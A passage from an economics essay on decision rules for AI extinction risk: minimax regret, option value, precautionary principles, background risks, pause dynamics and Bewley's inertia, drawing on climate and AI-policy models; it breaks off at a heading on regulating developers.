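Economists have not yet applied minimax regret to a full growth model of AI extinction, but they have applied it to climate change for years. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, describes maxmin as often too conservative and presents regret as the alternative. The largest recent application is *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026).

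They built 100 models by combining five scenarios for population and growth, two climate models, two assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. For each model they found the path of emissions cuts with the highest expected welfare. They then calculated the regret of each path in every model. The models are the states here, and ordinary probabilities apply only within each one, so the set-up corresponds to treating the experts' estimates of δ as states.

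The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C, whereas the highest peak across all the paths is 5°C. A planner who gives the models equal weight and maximises expected welfare reaches net zero nearly thirty years later.

A policy that emits about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much for the model that turns out to be true has about four times the average regret, and about fifteen times the largest regret, of one that emits 500 billion tonnes too little. Most of this difference comes from a damage estimate in which warming slows economic growth, so that each year's loss carries over into later years. The scenarios for population and growth also matter, because a policy designed for a low-emission future does badly if emissions turn out to be high.

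The factor of fifteen also reflects the narrow range of costs for cutting emissions in the 100 models. Rennels and colleagues found few usable estimates of these costs. Their two versions come from the same model and differ mainly in when society can start removing carbon from the air. If no state makes emissions cuts ruinously expensive, cutting too much can never cause very large regret.

It's also unclear how much of the thirty-year difference comes from aversion to regret. When Rennels and colleagues minimised average regret instead of maximum regret, the best path again ended emissions by 2050. But minimising average regret is by definition the same as maximising expected welfare with equal weights on the models, as Anderson and Zachary point out for costs, so the two methods should agree. They differ by almost thirty years, probably because the regret calculation considers only the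 100 paths, each tailored to one model, while the welfare calculation could use any path. This restriction may also explain part of the gap between expected welfare and minimax regret.

### Whether mistakes about AI are similarly lopsided

In the invented problem, wrongly proceeding causes about half as much regret as wrongly stopping. One might expect it to cause far more, because extinction, like the most harmful climate damages, has lasting effects. The result depends on the value of a successful transition. The table varies this value across the range that Jones's results imply for γ = 2 and keeps the experts' range for δ.

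| Value of success | Largest regret from stopping | Largest regret from proceeding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 (wealth only) | 0.04 | 0.27 | Stop |
| 1.08 (wealth only) | 0.07 | 0.24 | Stop |
| 1.25 (invented problem) | 0.24 | 0.13 | Proceed |
| 1.4 (life expectancy doubled) | 0.39 | 0.02 | Proceed |

If AI brings only wealth, proceeding is up to seven times worse than stopping, an asymmetry in the same direction as in the climate study. If AI also doubles life expectancy, stopping is almost twenty times worse than proceeding. The choice changes from stopping to proceeding when success is worth about 1.18.

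A planner who is also unsure of the value of success, and allows anything from 1.05 to 1.4, faces a maximum regret of 0.39 from stopping and 0.27 from proceeding, so the planner proceeds. Uncertainty about the benefits counted only against AI under maxmin, but under minimax regret it also raises the maximum regret from stopping. In climate models, the planner rarely has so much to lose by being careful.

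Sytsma (2025), in the RAND Corporation's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimates that forgoing autonomous AI through 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as Jones assumes, and output roughly equals consumption, those benefits would have to be worth between two and six months of life per person. For someone with forty years left, losing that much life is as bad as a 0.5 to 1.2 percent chance of death. By this rough comparison, the loss from pausing until 2045 would be much smaller than the loss from going ahead if δ is 5 or 30 percent. But the comparison leaves out the longer lives AI might bring, which produce the largest regrets from stopping in the table, and it assumes that the pause removes the danger instead of postponing it.

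So AI policy has no settled asymmetry like the one the climate study found. The asymmetry can go in either direction depending on the benefits a planner assumes, and economists know little more about those benefits than about δ.

### Testing policies against many futures

Robust decision making, the RAND technique that Farber recommends to regulators, often uses regret but does not choose a policy by regret alone. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) introduces the technique as an alternative to planning around a single best-estimate future. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. Analysts simulate a policy in thousands of futures, then use a statistical procedure to find what its failures have in common.

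In the invented problem, let δ vary from 1 to 30 percent and the value of success from 1.05 to 1.4. Proceeding does worse than stopping whenever δ exceeds 1 − 1/(value of success), which is 5 percent when success is worth 1.05 and 29 percent when it is worth 1.4. This condition is useful because the planner can see from it that the decision depends on the benefits as much as on the danger. If the analyst spaces the scenarios evenly, proceeding fails in 42 percent of them. That figure is less useful and possibly misleading, because reading it as a probability means giving every scenario equal weight without evidence.

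Few people have used the method for AI. Sytsma (2025) tested automation policies against thousands of futures in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, but studied growth and inequality, not extinction. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends the method to governments choosing which emergency capabilities to build, and suggests favouring those that are valuable in many futures, along with cheap protection against the most severe futures. Such measures are easier to agree on than a decision to proceed or stop, because a government can take them either way.

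*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would use the method to prepare think tanks for shocks such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It would combine the simulations with signposts, which are observable events that trigger a pre-agreed change of plan. A planner could then proceed with AI and commit to stopping if a given signpost appeared. The main difficulty, according to the proposal, is that when companies and governments keep their progress secret, a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to act. The problem is worse for extinction, because a signpost is useful only if there is some warning before the danger becomes fatal.

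## Economic versions of the precautionary principle

The planner can proceed with AI, stop for good, or wait and decide when more is known. Arguments for caution under uncertainty often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

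The precautionary principle gives a regulator little to calculate with. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, call it "devoid of practical content". Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interest groups can exploit gaps in the evidence and that governments can misuse the principle as a cover for protectionism. The term is used for at least three separate arguments. One is about the value of waiting for information, another about when a planner should ignore probabilities, and a third about small risks that people take repeatedly.

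### Waiting to find out which expert is right

Suppose the planner could learn which of the three experts is right before deciding. If δ were 1 or 5 percent, the planner would proceed, for a utility of 1.2375 or 1.1875. If it were 30 percent, the planner would stop and get 1 instead of 0.875. With equal weights on the experts, expected utility is 1.14, compared with 1.10 for proceeding immediately, so waiting is better if the delay lowers utility by less than about 0.04. This planner maximizes expected utility and has no aversion to ambiguity.

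The 0.04 is an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It comes entirely from the one case in three where the news prevents a mistake that would lead to a loss of 0.125. News that could not change the decision has no option value. Learning whether the first or the second expert is closer to the truth would be worthless here, because the planner proceeds either way.

How long a wait does this justify? Suppose the utilities in the problem arrive evenly over time and the planner discounts them at 3 percent a year. While waiting, people keep the lives they would have without AI and miss only the expected gain. Waiting t years is then worth

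1 + 0.142 × e^(−0.03t),

which stays above 1.10 for more than eleven years. That assumes the wait is certain to settle the dispute. If the chance is only one in two, the limit is about six years.

Waiting is valuable because a planner who stops can proceed later but cannot undo extinction. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about environmental damage in 1974, as did Claude Henry. For example, a government that holds off on damming a valley can build the dam later, but flooding the valley is hard to reverse. Gollier and colleagues credit these papers with showing that even a risk-neutral society, which values an extra dollar equally however rich it is, should favour flexible decisions if it expects to learn more.

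The argument weakens if precaution is also hard to undo. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad, who observed in 1996 that a society cannot get its money back if it invests in pollution control and then learns that the pollution is harmless.

### When better science later means less caution now

A planner usually has to decide how much AI to use, rather than whether to use it at all. Gollier and colleagues show that knowing scientists will understand the danger better in the next decade often favours using more AI in this one, although the planner might expect it to favour using less.

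In a model by Gollier and colleagues, people consume a good today and again later. The good may be toxic, and the damage depends on total consumption. Before the second round, scientists learn something about the toxicity. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies with the same beliefs today, one of which expects better science. The precautionary principle gains some support if that society consumes less today.

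Better science has two opposite effects on how much a planner holds back today. It lets people match their later consumption to the true danger, which makes them better off on average, so there is less reason to hold back now for their sake. But it also makes their welfare depend more on what scientists find, because they will consume heavily after reassuring news and cut back after bad news. A planner may respond to that uncertainty by holding back more today, much as a worker with an uncertain income saves more.

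The strength of this response depends on what economists call prudence, which measures how quickly risk aversion pushes people to save when the future becomes less certain. Better science justifies more caution today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion:

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′),

where v is the utility function and the primes mark its derivatives. Under constant relative risk aversion, the left side is (γ + 1)/c and the right side is 2γ/c, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. With log utility the two effects cancel. At any γ above 1, the society that expects better science consumes more today.

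In one of their simulations with γ = 0.5, better science lowers today's consumption from 10 units to 4. Consumption falls below 2 if people also cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays naturally, because irreversibility adds an option value. With γ = 2, irreversibility still favours caution but the other effects oppose it, and the direction of the simulated result depends on the level of scientific progress. For most utility functions outside the standard families, there is no general rule.

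This complicates the economics of AI. In Jones's models, a planner with a γ of 2 or 3 is cautious about extinction, but in the model by Gollier and colleagues, the same planner should take fewer precautions today if they expect scientific progress. A planner with a γ below 1 would accept almost any extinction risk for enough growth in Jones's models, but in the Gollier model should take more precautions today if they expect to learn more about the risk.

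The two results concern different dangers, however. The toxic good resembles AI harms that build up with use, such as dependence on systems that nobody fully understands, and people could offset these harms later by using AI less. Nobody could adjust after a single transition that killed everyone. The option value of 0.04 does not require γ to be below 1.

### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt AI if it learns about the danger over time. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one, and every sector can use it. With some probability, the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If this disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some sectors cannot switch back to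 the old one.

Crucially, the timing of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each quiet year therefore makes the planner more optimistic, even if nobody is using AI. A sector should switch when

yearly gain from switching > (probability that a disaster lies ahead) × (its hazard rate if so) × (chance that the sector cannot switch back) × (value lost if it cannot).

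The gain on the left rises as the technology improves, while the probability on the right falls. Sectors switch one at a time, starting with those with the least potential damage, and adoption eventually speeds up.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 percent. They chose twice the median estimate of existential risk in a 2022 survey of AI experts in order to cover lesser disasters too. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and damages are one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

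A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 percent, permanent damage that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount, and damage that grows by 3.8 percent a year has a present value of 500 times that amount. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The size of the effect depends on growth being close to the discount rate and on the planner being risk-neutral. If extra consumption added less utility as people got richer, both the benefits and the damage in a very rich future would count for less. The effect reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

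Some of the delay is unrelated to learning. It arises because the example assumes that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so early adoption gains little. By their formula, at 2.6 percent growth the first sectors switch after 18 years. If the new technology started out 20 percent more productive, they would switch after 3 years, but full adoption would still take 35 years instead of 43. With a more realistic start, the example therefore still supports slow adoption in the most dangerous sectors but no longer supports a long initial pause.

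Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt AI too early. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but a uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. That order may be wrong, since disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman show that keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely can be better than leaving firms alone.

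### Learning by using AI

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a draft of an article published in 2025, Gans (2024) assumes that people must use AI to learn whether it is safe. This one change often reverses the advice given by models in which people can learn without using it.

His model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit and, with some probability, a larger harm. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so society learns nothing if no one uses AI.

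The table uses the model to show how much of the economy should use AI in the first period if the harm is five times as large as the benefit and both periods count equally. Without learning, the planner adopts AI if the probability of harm is below 20 percent, the same cutoff as in the invented problem. In the last column, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, learning does not require use, and tests have a 50 percent chance of revealing a harm before the second period.

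| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| 16% | 100% | 100% | 66% | 0% |
| 22% | 0% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the planner can undo adoption, even a 30 percent probability of harm justifies using AI everywhere for one period. The expected loss in that period is half the benefit, but the planner then has a 70 percent chance of going on with an AI that everyone knows to be safe. If adoption is irreversible, learning by use makes an optimistic planner more careful and a mildly pessimistic one bolder. (These figures follow from Gans's payoffs. The draft prints higher cutoffs for pessimistic planners, which those payoffs do not support.)

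*Economic Policy*'s account for general readers, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head" when only real-world use reveals harms. That is accurate for reversible harms but overstated for irreversible ones, because even an optimistic planner then has reason to hold back.

Each way of learning is realistic for some harms. Gans points out that regulators already test drugs and building materials before people use them. Such tests are less informative when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a private firm that learns both by scaling up and by waiting.

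Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his result doesn't directly apply to extinction, because no one would survive to learn from it. The planner can learn by use only if a limited trial reveals the danger while carrying only part of the risk. In the invented problem, suppose a trial shows which expert is right but carries a tenth of the total extinction risk. If the third expert is right, humanity has a 97 percent chance of surviving the trial, and the planner then stops. This plan is worth 1.13, compared with 1.10 for proceeding outright. Ignoring any losses from delay, the trial is worth running as long as it carries less than about 42 percent of the total risk. If danger appears only when a developer builds one sufficiently capable system, a trial large enough to be informative might exceed that limit.

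Irreversibility also depends partly on policy. Gans suggests that governments fund several AI designs, so that people have something to switch to if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites research on nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons steered later reactors away from safer and more efficient designs.

### Rawls's conditions for looking only at the worst case

Another form of the precautionary principle does not use probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls, in his work on justice, argued that in special circumstances people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule, maximin, ranks options by their worst outcome, whereas maxmin ranks them by expected utility under the worst prior. In the invented problem, the worst outcome of proceeding is extinction, with a utility of zero, so a planner using maximin stops even if every expert puts δ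 at 1 percent.

Rawls limited the rule to cases that meet three conditions, which Sunstein sets out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). First, people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of those probabilities. Second, they care very little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. Third, the other options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a rule for regulators in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) and added that the threat must be realistic.

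Extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. (Sunstein's main objections to maximin concern precautions that sacrifice large benefits or create grave risks of their own.) The condition about probabilities is harder to judge. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty from "bounded uncertainty", where the probability lies within a known range. The experts in the invented problem give the planner such a range, 1 to 30 percent, and ignoring it would waste information. Real experts' estimates run from effectively zero to 99 percent, which is much closer to Rawls's case.

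Gardiner's extra requirement makes it hard to leave probabilities out altogether. To decide that extinction by AI is realistic, a regulator has to judge that its probability isn't negligible, and LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about that.

The condition that the forgone gains matter little is the hardest one for AI to meet. It may hold for a rich country if AI brings only wealth, since extra wealth adds little to the value of the future in Jones's results for γ = 2. But if AI would also double life expectancy, few people would consider the forgone gains small.

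The condition also fails sooner for poorer people. On Jones's scale, someone living on half of American consumption has a utility of 5, and the ceiling is 7. Unlimited wealth would raise that person's utility by 40 percent, even if they lived no longer. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that gain, but perhaps not within their lifetime.

Even where the condition holds, maximin adds less to the expected-utility rule than it seems to. If a successful transition is worth 1.01, an expected-utility maximiser stops whenever δ exceeds 1 percent. The planner needs to know less about δ to justify stopping when the gains matter less. The two rules differ mainly when δ might be tiny, and in that case Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic may rule out maximin anyway.

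Philosophers also disagree about whether ignorance is what justifies precaution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues instead that people should give more weight to worse outcomes even when they know the probabilities. One simple way to do this is to square the probability of the better outcome. If everyone agreed that δ was exactly 12 percent, proceeding would be worth 0.88² × 1.25 = 0.97, and the planner would stop. Better evidence about δ would remove the case for caution if it rested on Rawls's first condition, but not if it rested on this extra weight for worse outcomes. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) casts doubt on whether any single principle captures people's intuitions, and argues that a collection of practices from navigation captures them better.

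### Small risks taken many times

Nassim Taleb and co-authors have pressed the argument from ruin, which concerns risks that people take repeatedly. Someone who takes a 1 percent chance of ruin 100 times has a 63 percent chance of being ruined (1 − 0.99^100), even though each risk may look acceptable on its own. At any fixed risk above zero, ruin becomes certain if the exposures never end.

Whether this applies to AI depends on what counts as an exposure. Suppose each new generation of AI carries an independent risk of extinction and the benefits come only at the end. The cumulative risk exceeds the invented problem's 20 percent cutoff at the 23rd generation if each carries a 1 percent risk, and at the fifth if each carries 5 percent. If the two experts' figures are for one generation and many more are to come, both might therefore favour stopping, even though their estimates justify proceeding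 once.

The risks may not be independent, though. One fact about how machines learn may determine whether advanced AI is controllable, so that whoever survives the first dangerous generation is safe from then on. If there is a 1 percent chance that this fact is unfavourable, the total risk is still 1 percent after 100 generations. Between this case and full independence, uncertainty about the risk per generation lowers the total risk for a given average risk per generation, as it does with hazard rates.

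In some economic models, the total risk of catastrophe keeps growing as people use the technology, while in others it is limited. The hazard rate never falls in Jones's simpler model, but in his other model the risk is taken only once. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability of a disaster can never exceed the initial 20 percent, however long people use the technology.

Repeated independent risks don't make ruin certain if they shrink fast enough. If the first generation of AI systems carries a 1 percent risk and better safety methods halve it with each new generation, the total risk never reaches 2 percent, though the risk could instead grow as systems become more capable. The argument from ruin is therefore strongest against accepting the same small risk indefinitely, and much weaker against a dangerous transition that leads to lasting safety.

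Expected utility already accounts for repetition if the planner evaluates the whole sequence. Suppose the average δ of 12 percent comes from 100 equal and independent steps, each with a risk of 0.13 percent. If the benefits come only after the last step, the sequence is still worth 1.10. The planner goes wrong by treating 0.13 percent as negligible at every step without asking how many steps remain.

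The early steps may not show a planner which picture is right. Taleb and co-authors, in a passage that Sunstein quotes, warn that "A lack of observations of explicit harm does not show absence of hidden risks." In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated danger because a disaster, if one is coming, could strike at any time. But if AI instead becomes dangerous only above some level of capability, a hundred safe generations below that level provide almost no evidence about the next one.

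## When delay has a worst case too

Maxmin favours stopping in the invented problem because stopping is assumed to give a utility of 1 whatever happens. But humanity could still die out in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic without advanced AI, and delay might create dangers of its own. If stopping also has a bad worst case, maxmin does not automatically favour it.

### Costs, miracles and new risks

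Sunstein describes three ways in which eliminating a worst case can go wrong. The precaution may impose high costs and risks, prevent very large benefits (which he calls "miracles"), or create new dangers whose probabilities nobody knows. He gives AI as an example, since regulators who ruled out its worst cases would also give up extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety.

To illustrate the costs, Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and some lesser disasters, some 90 percent likely, all expensive to prevent. Under maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, the society deals with the catastrophes first and may have nothing left for the disasters that will almost certainly happen. To illustrate the benefits, he imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. A regulator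 following maximin would ban it, but Sunstein might well allow it. He wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much society gives up to avoid it. They can often answer both roughly without probabilities.

Sunstein nevertheless ends by calling strong protection against AI reasonable if nobody knows the chance of catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If society takes too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". His conclusion is fair if excessive precaution only wastes money, but it does not follow if a precaution could itself lead to catastrophe, a possibility he lists but hardly develops.

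### The 12.5 percent threshold

Suppose that some other catastrophe causes extinction with probability b if the planner stops, and that a successful AI would remove this danger. Stopping is then worth 1 − b instead of 1. Proceeding is still worth 0.875 under the third expert's estimate, the worst in the set. A maxmin planner evaluates stopping at the largest b they consider plausible, so they proceed if that value exceeds 12.5 percent.

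The table shows how this threshold changes with the most pessimistic estimate of δ, and what happens if a successful AI removes only half of the background risk.

| Highest plausible δ | Worst-case value of proceeding (all background risk removed) | Threshold if AI removes all background risk | Threshold if AI removes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.94 | 6% | 12% |
| 30% | 0.875 | 12.5% | 22% |
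| 50% | 0.625 | 37.5% | 55% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99% | 99% |

Pessimism about pandemics can therefore lead a maxmin planner to choose AI, if the pessimistic forecast for pandemics is worse than the one for AI. If the forecast for AI is worse, the planner avoids AI.

Maximin gives the planner no answer, because the worst outcome of both options is now extinction, however unlikely. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar tie without numbers. It starts from Anthony DiGiovanni's view that nobody is justified in preferring either pausing AI or continuing, since neither is better in every possible future. The post instead compares the worst cases, both of which involve an AI with unintended goals. Without a pause, developers deploy it before anyone notices the problem. With a pause, reckless developers carry on, and careful ones later release all at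 once everything they have built up. Maxmin can break such a tie because it takes account of how likely each disaster is.

### Other catastrophes during the wait

A background danger usually builds up over many years, and people enjoy the years before it strikes. If its hazard rate is h and the planner discounts the future at rate r, the danger destroys a share h/(r + h) of the value of a future without AI. That share exceeds 12.5 percent when h is more than a seventh of r, or about 0.43 percent a year at a discount rate of 3 percent.

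Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, set today's hazard from human-made catastrophes at about 0.1 percent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that hazard would reduce the future's value by only 3.2 percent, so a maxmin planner would still stop, and would proceed only if the discount rate were below 0.7 percent. Even this calculation overstates the case for AI, because the 0.1 percent includes any catastrophes that AI itself might cause.

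Their main argument does not depend on the figure. If the hazard depends on how advanced technology is, a society that stops developing keeps its present hazard forever and will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Returning the world to 1924 might lower the hazard for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. Faster progress gets society through the dangerous stages sooner. It also makes people richer, and if γ is above 1, they then give up enough consumption for safety that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. In a simulation with γ = 1.5, the hazard peaks in about 25 years and then falls, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent.

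This is an argument against stopping for good, and a much weaker one against a pause. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year delay would reduce it by about as much. Lowering δ from 30 to 29 percent during the delay would more than make up for that.

The argument also depends on all technologies speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve on a fixed schedule, and faster growth in everything else lowers the chance of survival to zero. AI policy might have a similar effect if it speeds up dangerous inventions more than protective ones.

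Finally, the argument works best for dangers that come from having a technology. If the danger lies in developing it, each new technology is a single risky experiment. Running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never running them avoids it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner place Jones's model of AI in this category and find that acceleration may raise or lower the risk there. The argument is therefore weakest for the kind of risk that δ represents.

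### A less careful rival

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In one, the work moves to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. In another, the pause exempts national security, so development moves from civilian companies to the military. He argues from incentives rather than data, and considers these outcomes plausible without estimating how likely they are.

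A rival matters to a maxmin planner only if the rival is more dangerous than the planner. Suppose everyone would share the benefits of the rival's success. If the rival's AI has at most a 30 percent chance of causing extinction, stopping is worth at least 0.875 even if the rival is sure to go ahead, so the planner has no reason to race. If the chance could be as high as 50 percent, the planner proceeds once the rival is more than one-third likely to go ahead.

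These figures assume that the planner prevents the rival's attempt by going first. If the rival would build its AI anyway, going first adds the planner's own risk to the rival's. A leading developer can also pause until a competitor catches up, although Bostrom notes that current leads are only a few months.

### A pause that nobody ends

In the invented problem, stopping already means stopping for good, with a utility of 1, so the risk that a pause becomes permanent does not make the worst case worse, but it does make waiting less attractive. A planner who can learn which expert is right before deciding values waiting at 1.14, compared with 1.10 for proceeding now. If the pause becomes permanent with probability q, waiting is worth about 1.14 − 0.14q, before any other losses from delay. Under expected utility, waiting is better only if q is below about 29 percent.

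*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, gives a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. That range covers every route to a long ban, including laws that nobody intended as a temporary pause, so it is not an estimate of q.

The essay's evidence comes from earlier moratoria. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. But a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty ban in 1963, and bans on human cloning have lasted. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months, then made the suspension part of a plan to close all its reactors. These few selected examples show that pauses can become permanent, but not how often they do. Few of the banned activities promised benefits as large as those people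 expect from AI.

The essay argues that those benefits would tempt countries to break a ban. It also predicts that training costs will fall so far that even an international measure that raised hardware prices about tenfold might delay development by only a decade. Keeping the ban for more than a few decades might take a global police state. A permanent pause and a rival that breaks the pause largely rule each other out, so a planner should not add their full losses together. The police state is a more serious worst case, because a regime strong enough to enforce the ban might also be able to prevent anyone from ending it.

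A pause is easier to reverse than extinction, but ending it may become riskier over time. If companies keep accumulating computing power that they aren't yet allowed to use, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends. Governments that foresee this may keep extending the pause. Bostrom adds that people may postpone the launch each time the date arrives.

### People who die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play are safe.

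He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Proceeding raises life expectancy if

(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any δ below 97 percent. This startling cutoff depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, which Bostrom uses in later models, the same death rates give a cutoff of 44 percent. If medicine adds only 20 years of life and the planner does not discount, the cutoff is 33 percent.

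Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In his model without discounting, a planner who starts with a δ of 30 percent waits four and a half years and launches when δ has fallen to 19 percent. A planner who starts at 12 percent launches at once. When δ is 30 percent, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers δ by more than about 1.7 percentage points. Bostrom's more detailed models often favour a pause of months or a few years, ideally after developers have built a system they can test but before they deploy it.

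The invented problem already includes deaths from disease, since people go on dying at today's rates if the planner stops, and the value of 1.25 for success includes modestly longer lives. Treating those deaths as a worst case of delay would count them twice. A planner persuaded by Bostrom should instead raise the value of success. Once that value exceeds about 1.43, a maxmin planner proceeds even with δ at 30 percent and no background risk.

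The main objection to Bostrom's calculation is that it counts only people alive now. In 2003, he included everyone who might live in the future and concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years might be justified if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point, as *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* recounts. Each death during a pause is as irreversible as extinction for the person who dies, but humanity survives the pause and can still have descendants. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set this wider perspective aside and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

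In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom also objects that the calculation ignores what people want. He expects that most would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. People's interests would still conflict after a majority vote. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have less time to wait and more to gain from an early launch.

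Like Jones's models, Bostrom's formula also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Someone who rejects killing almost everyone so that the rest can live for centuries therefore has reason to distrust the 97 percent cutoff.

### Bewley's rule and the choice of default

A maxmin planner can rank any two options. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), first circulated in 1986, drops the assumption that people can always do so. Under Bewley's rule, which he calls inertia, an alternative replaces the default only if it is better under every prior. In the invented problem, the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the 20 percent cutoff, so the planner keeps the default, whichever option that is.

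Background risk has less influence when stopping is the default than it does under maxmin. The planner proceeds only if proceeding is better under every combination of estimates, so even the lowest plausible estimate of background risk would have to exceed 12.5 percent. A single high estimate of pandemic risk could change a maxmin planner's decision, but not this planner's.

Inertia protects the planner from careless switching. Suppose the planner switches from stopping, worth 1, to proceeding because neither is clearly better. Before anyone has built the AI, the planner switches again, to a wasteful way of stopping worth 0.99. Neither switch breaks the rule about priors, but together they leave the planner with 0.99 instead of 1. Inertia prevents both switches. It does not show that the default is good, and Bewley himself says that inertia "is not a consequence of rationality".

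In one version of Bewley's theory, the default is what people had already planned to do, and they compare a surprising new alternative with it. The default for AI therefore depends on whose plans count. If the companies' plans count, the default is continued development, and a pause is the new alternative. But the planner acts for the whole of society, which never adopted those plans, and for everyone outside the companies the new alternative is advanced AI. Regulators take a similar view of new drugs when they require tests before people use them.

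Neither default keeps the world as it is, because development changes the world even if no government decides anything, and holding AI at its present level would require enforcement. For a short pause, the present level is the more defensible default, since a planner who pauses by mistake can usually proceed later. This argument rests on the irreversibility of extinction and does not follow from Bewley's rule. The argument weakens as the pause gets longer, because background risk accumulates and enforcement must become stricter.

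In Bewley's theory, an option that someone accepts can also become the default for the next choice. If society accepts each new generation of AI, anyone who wants to stop must show that, under every prior, stopping is better than the latest plan.

Bewley's theory also gives governments a reason to plan for a pause before they need one. In one of his examples, a person borrows against future income without considering that insurance might be offered later. When it is offered, there is at least one prior under which buying it is no better than keeping the existing plan, so the person refuses. Someone who had allowed for the offer could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy the insurance, which would have been better under every prior. A government with no plan for pausing AI could likewise find, when the chance comes, that a pause is no longer better than its existing plan under every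 prior.

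## Regulating developers who know more than the regulator

Companies, rather than governments, usually decide how far to develop AI, and they learn things along the way that officials can't see. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what a regulator should do when it has no idea what a developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, adds what the regulator and the developer can learn by waiting. In both papers, the regulator judges each policy by its worst case across the ways the developer might privately learn, but its own estimate of the danger is a single number.

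### A developer who learns in private

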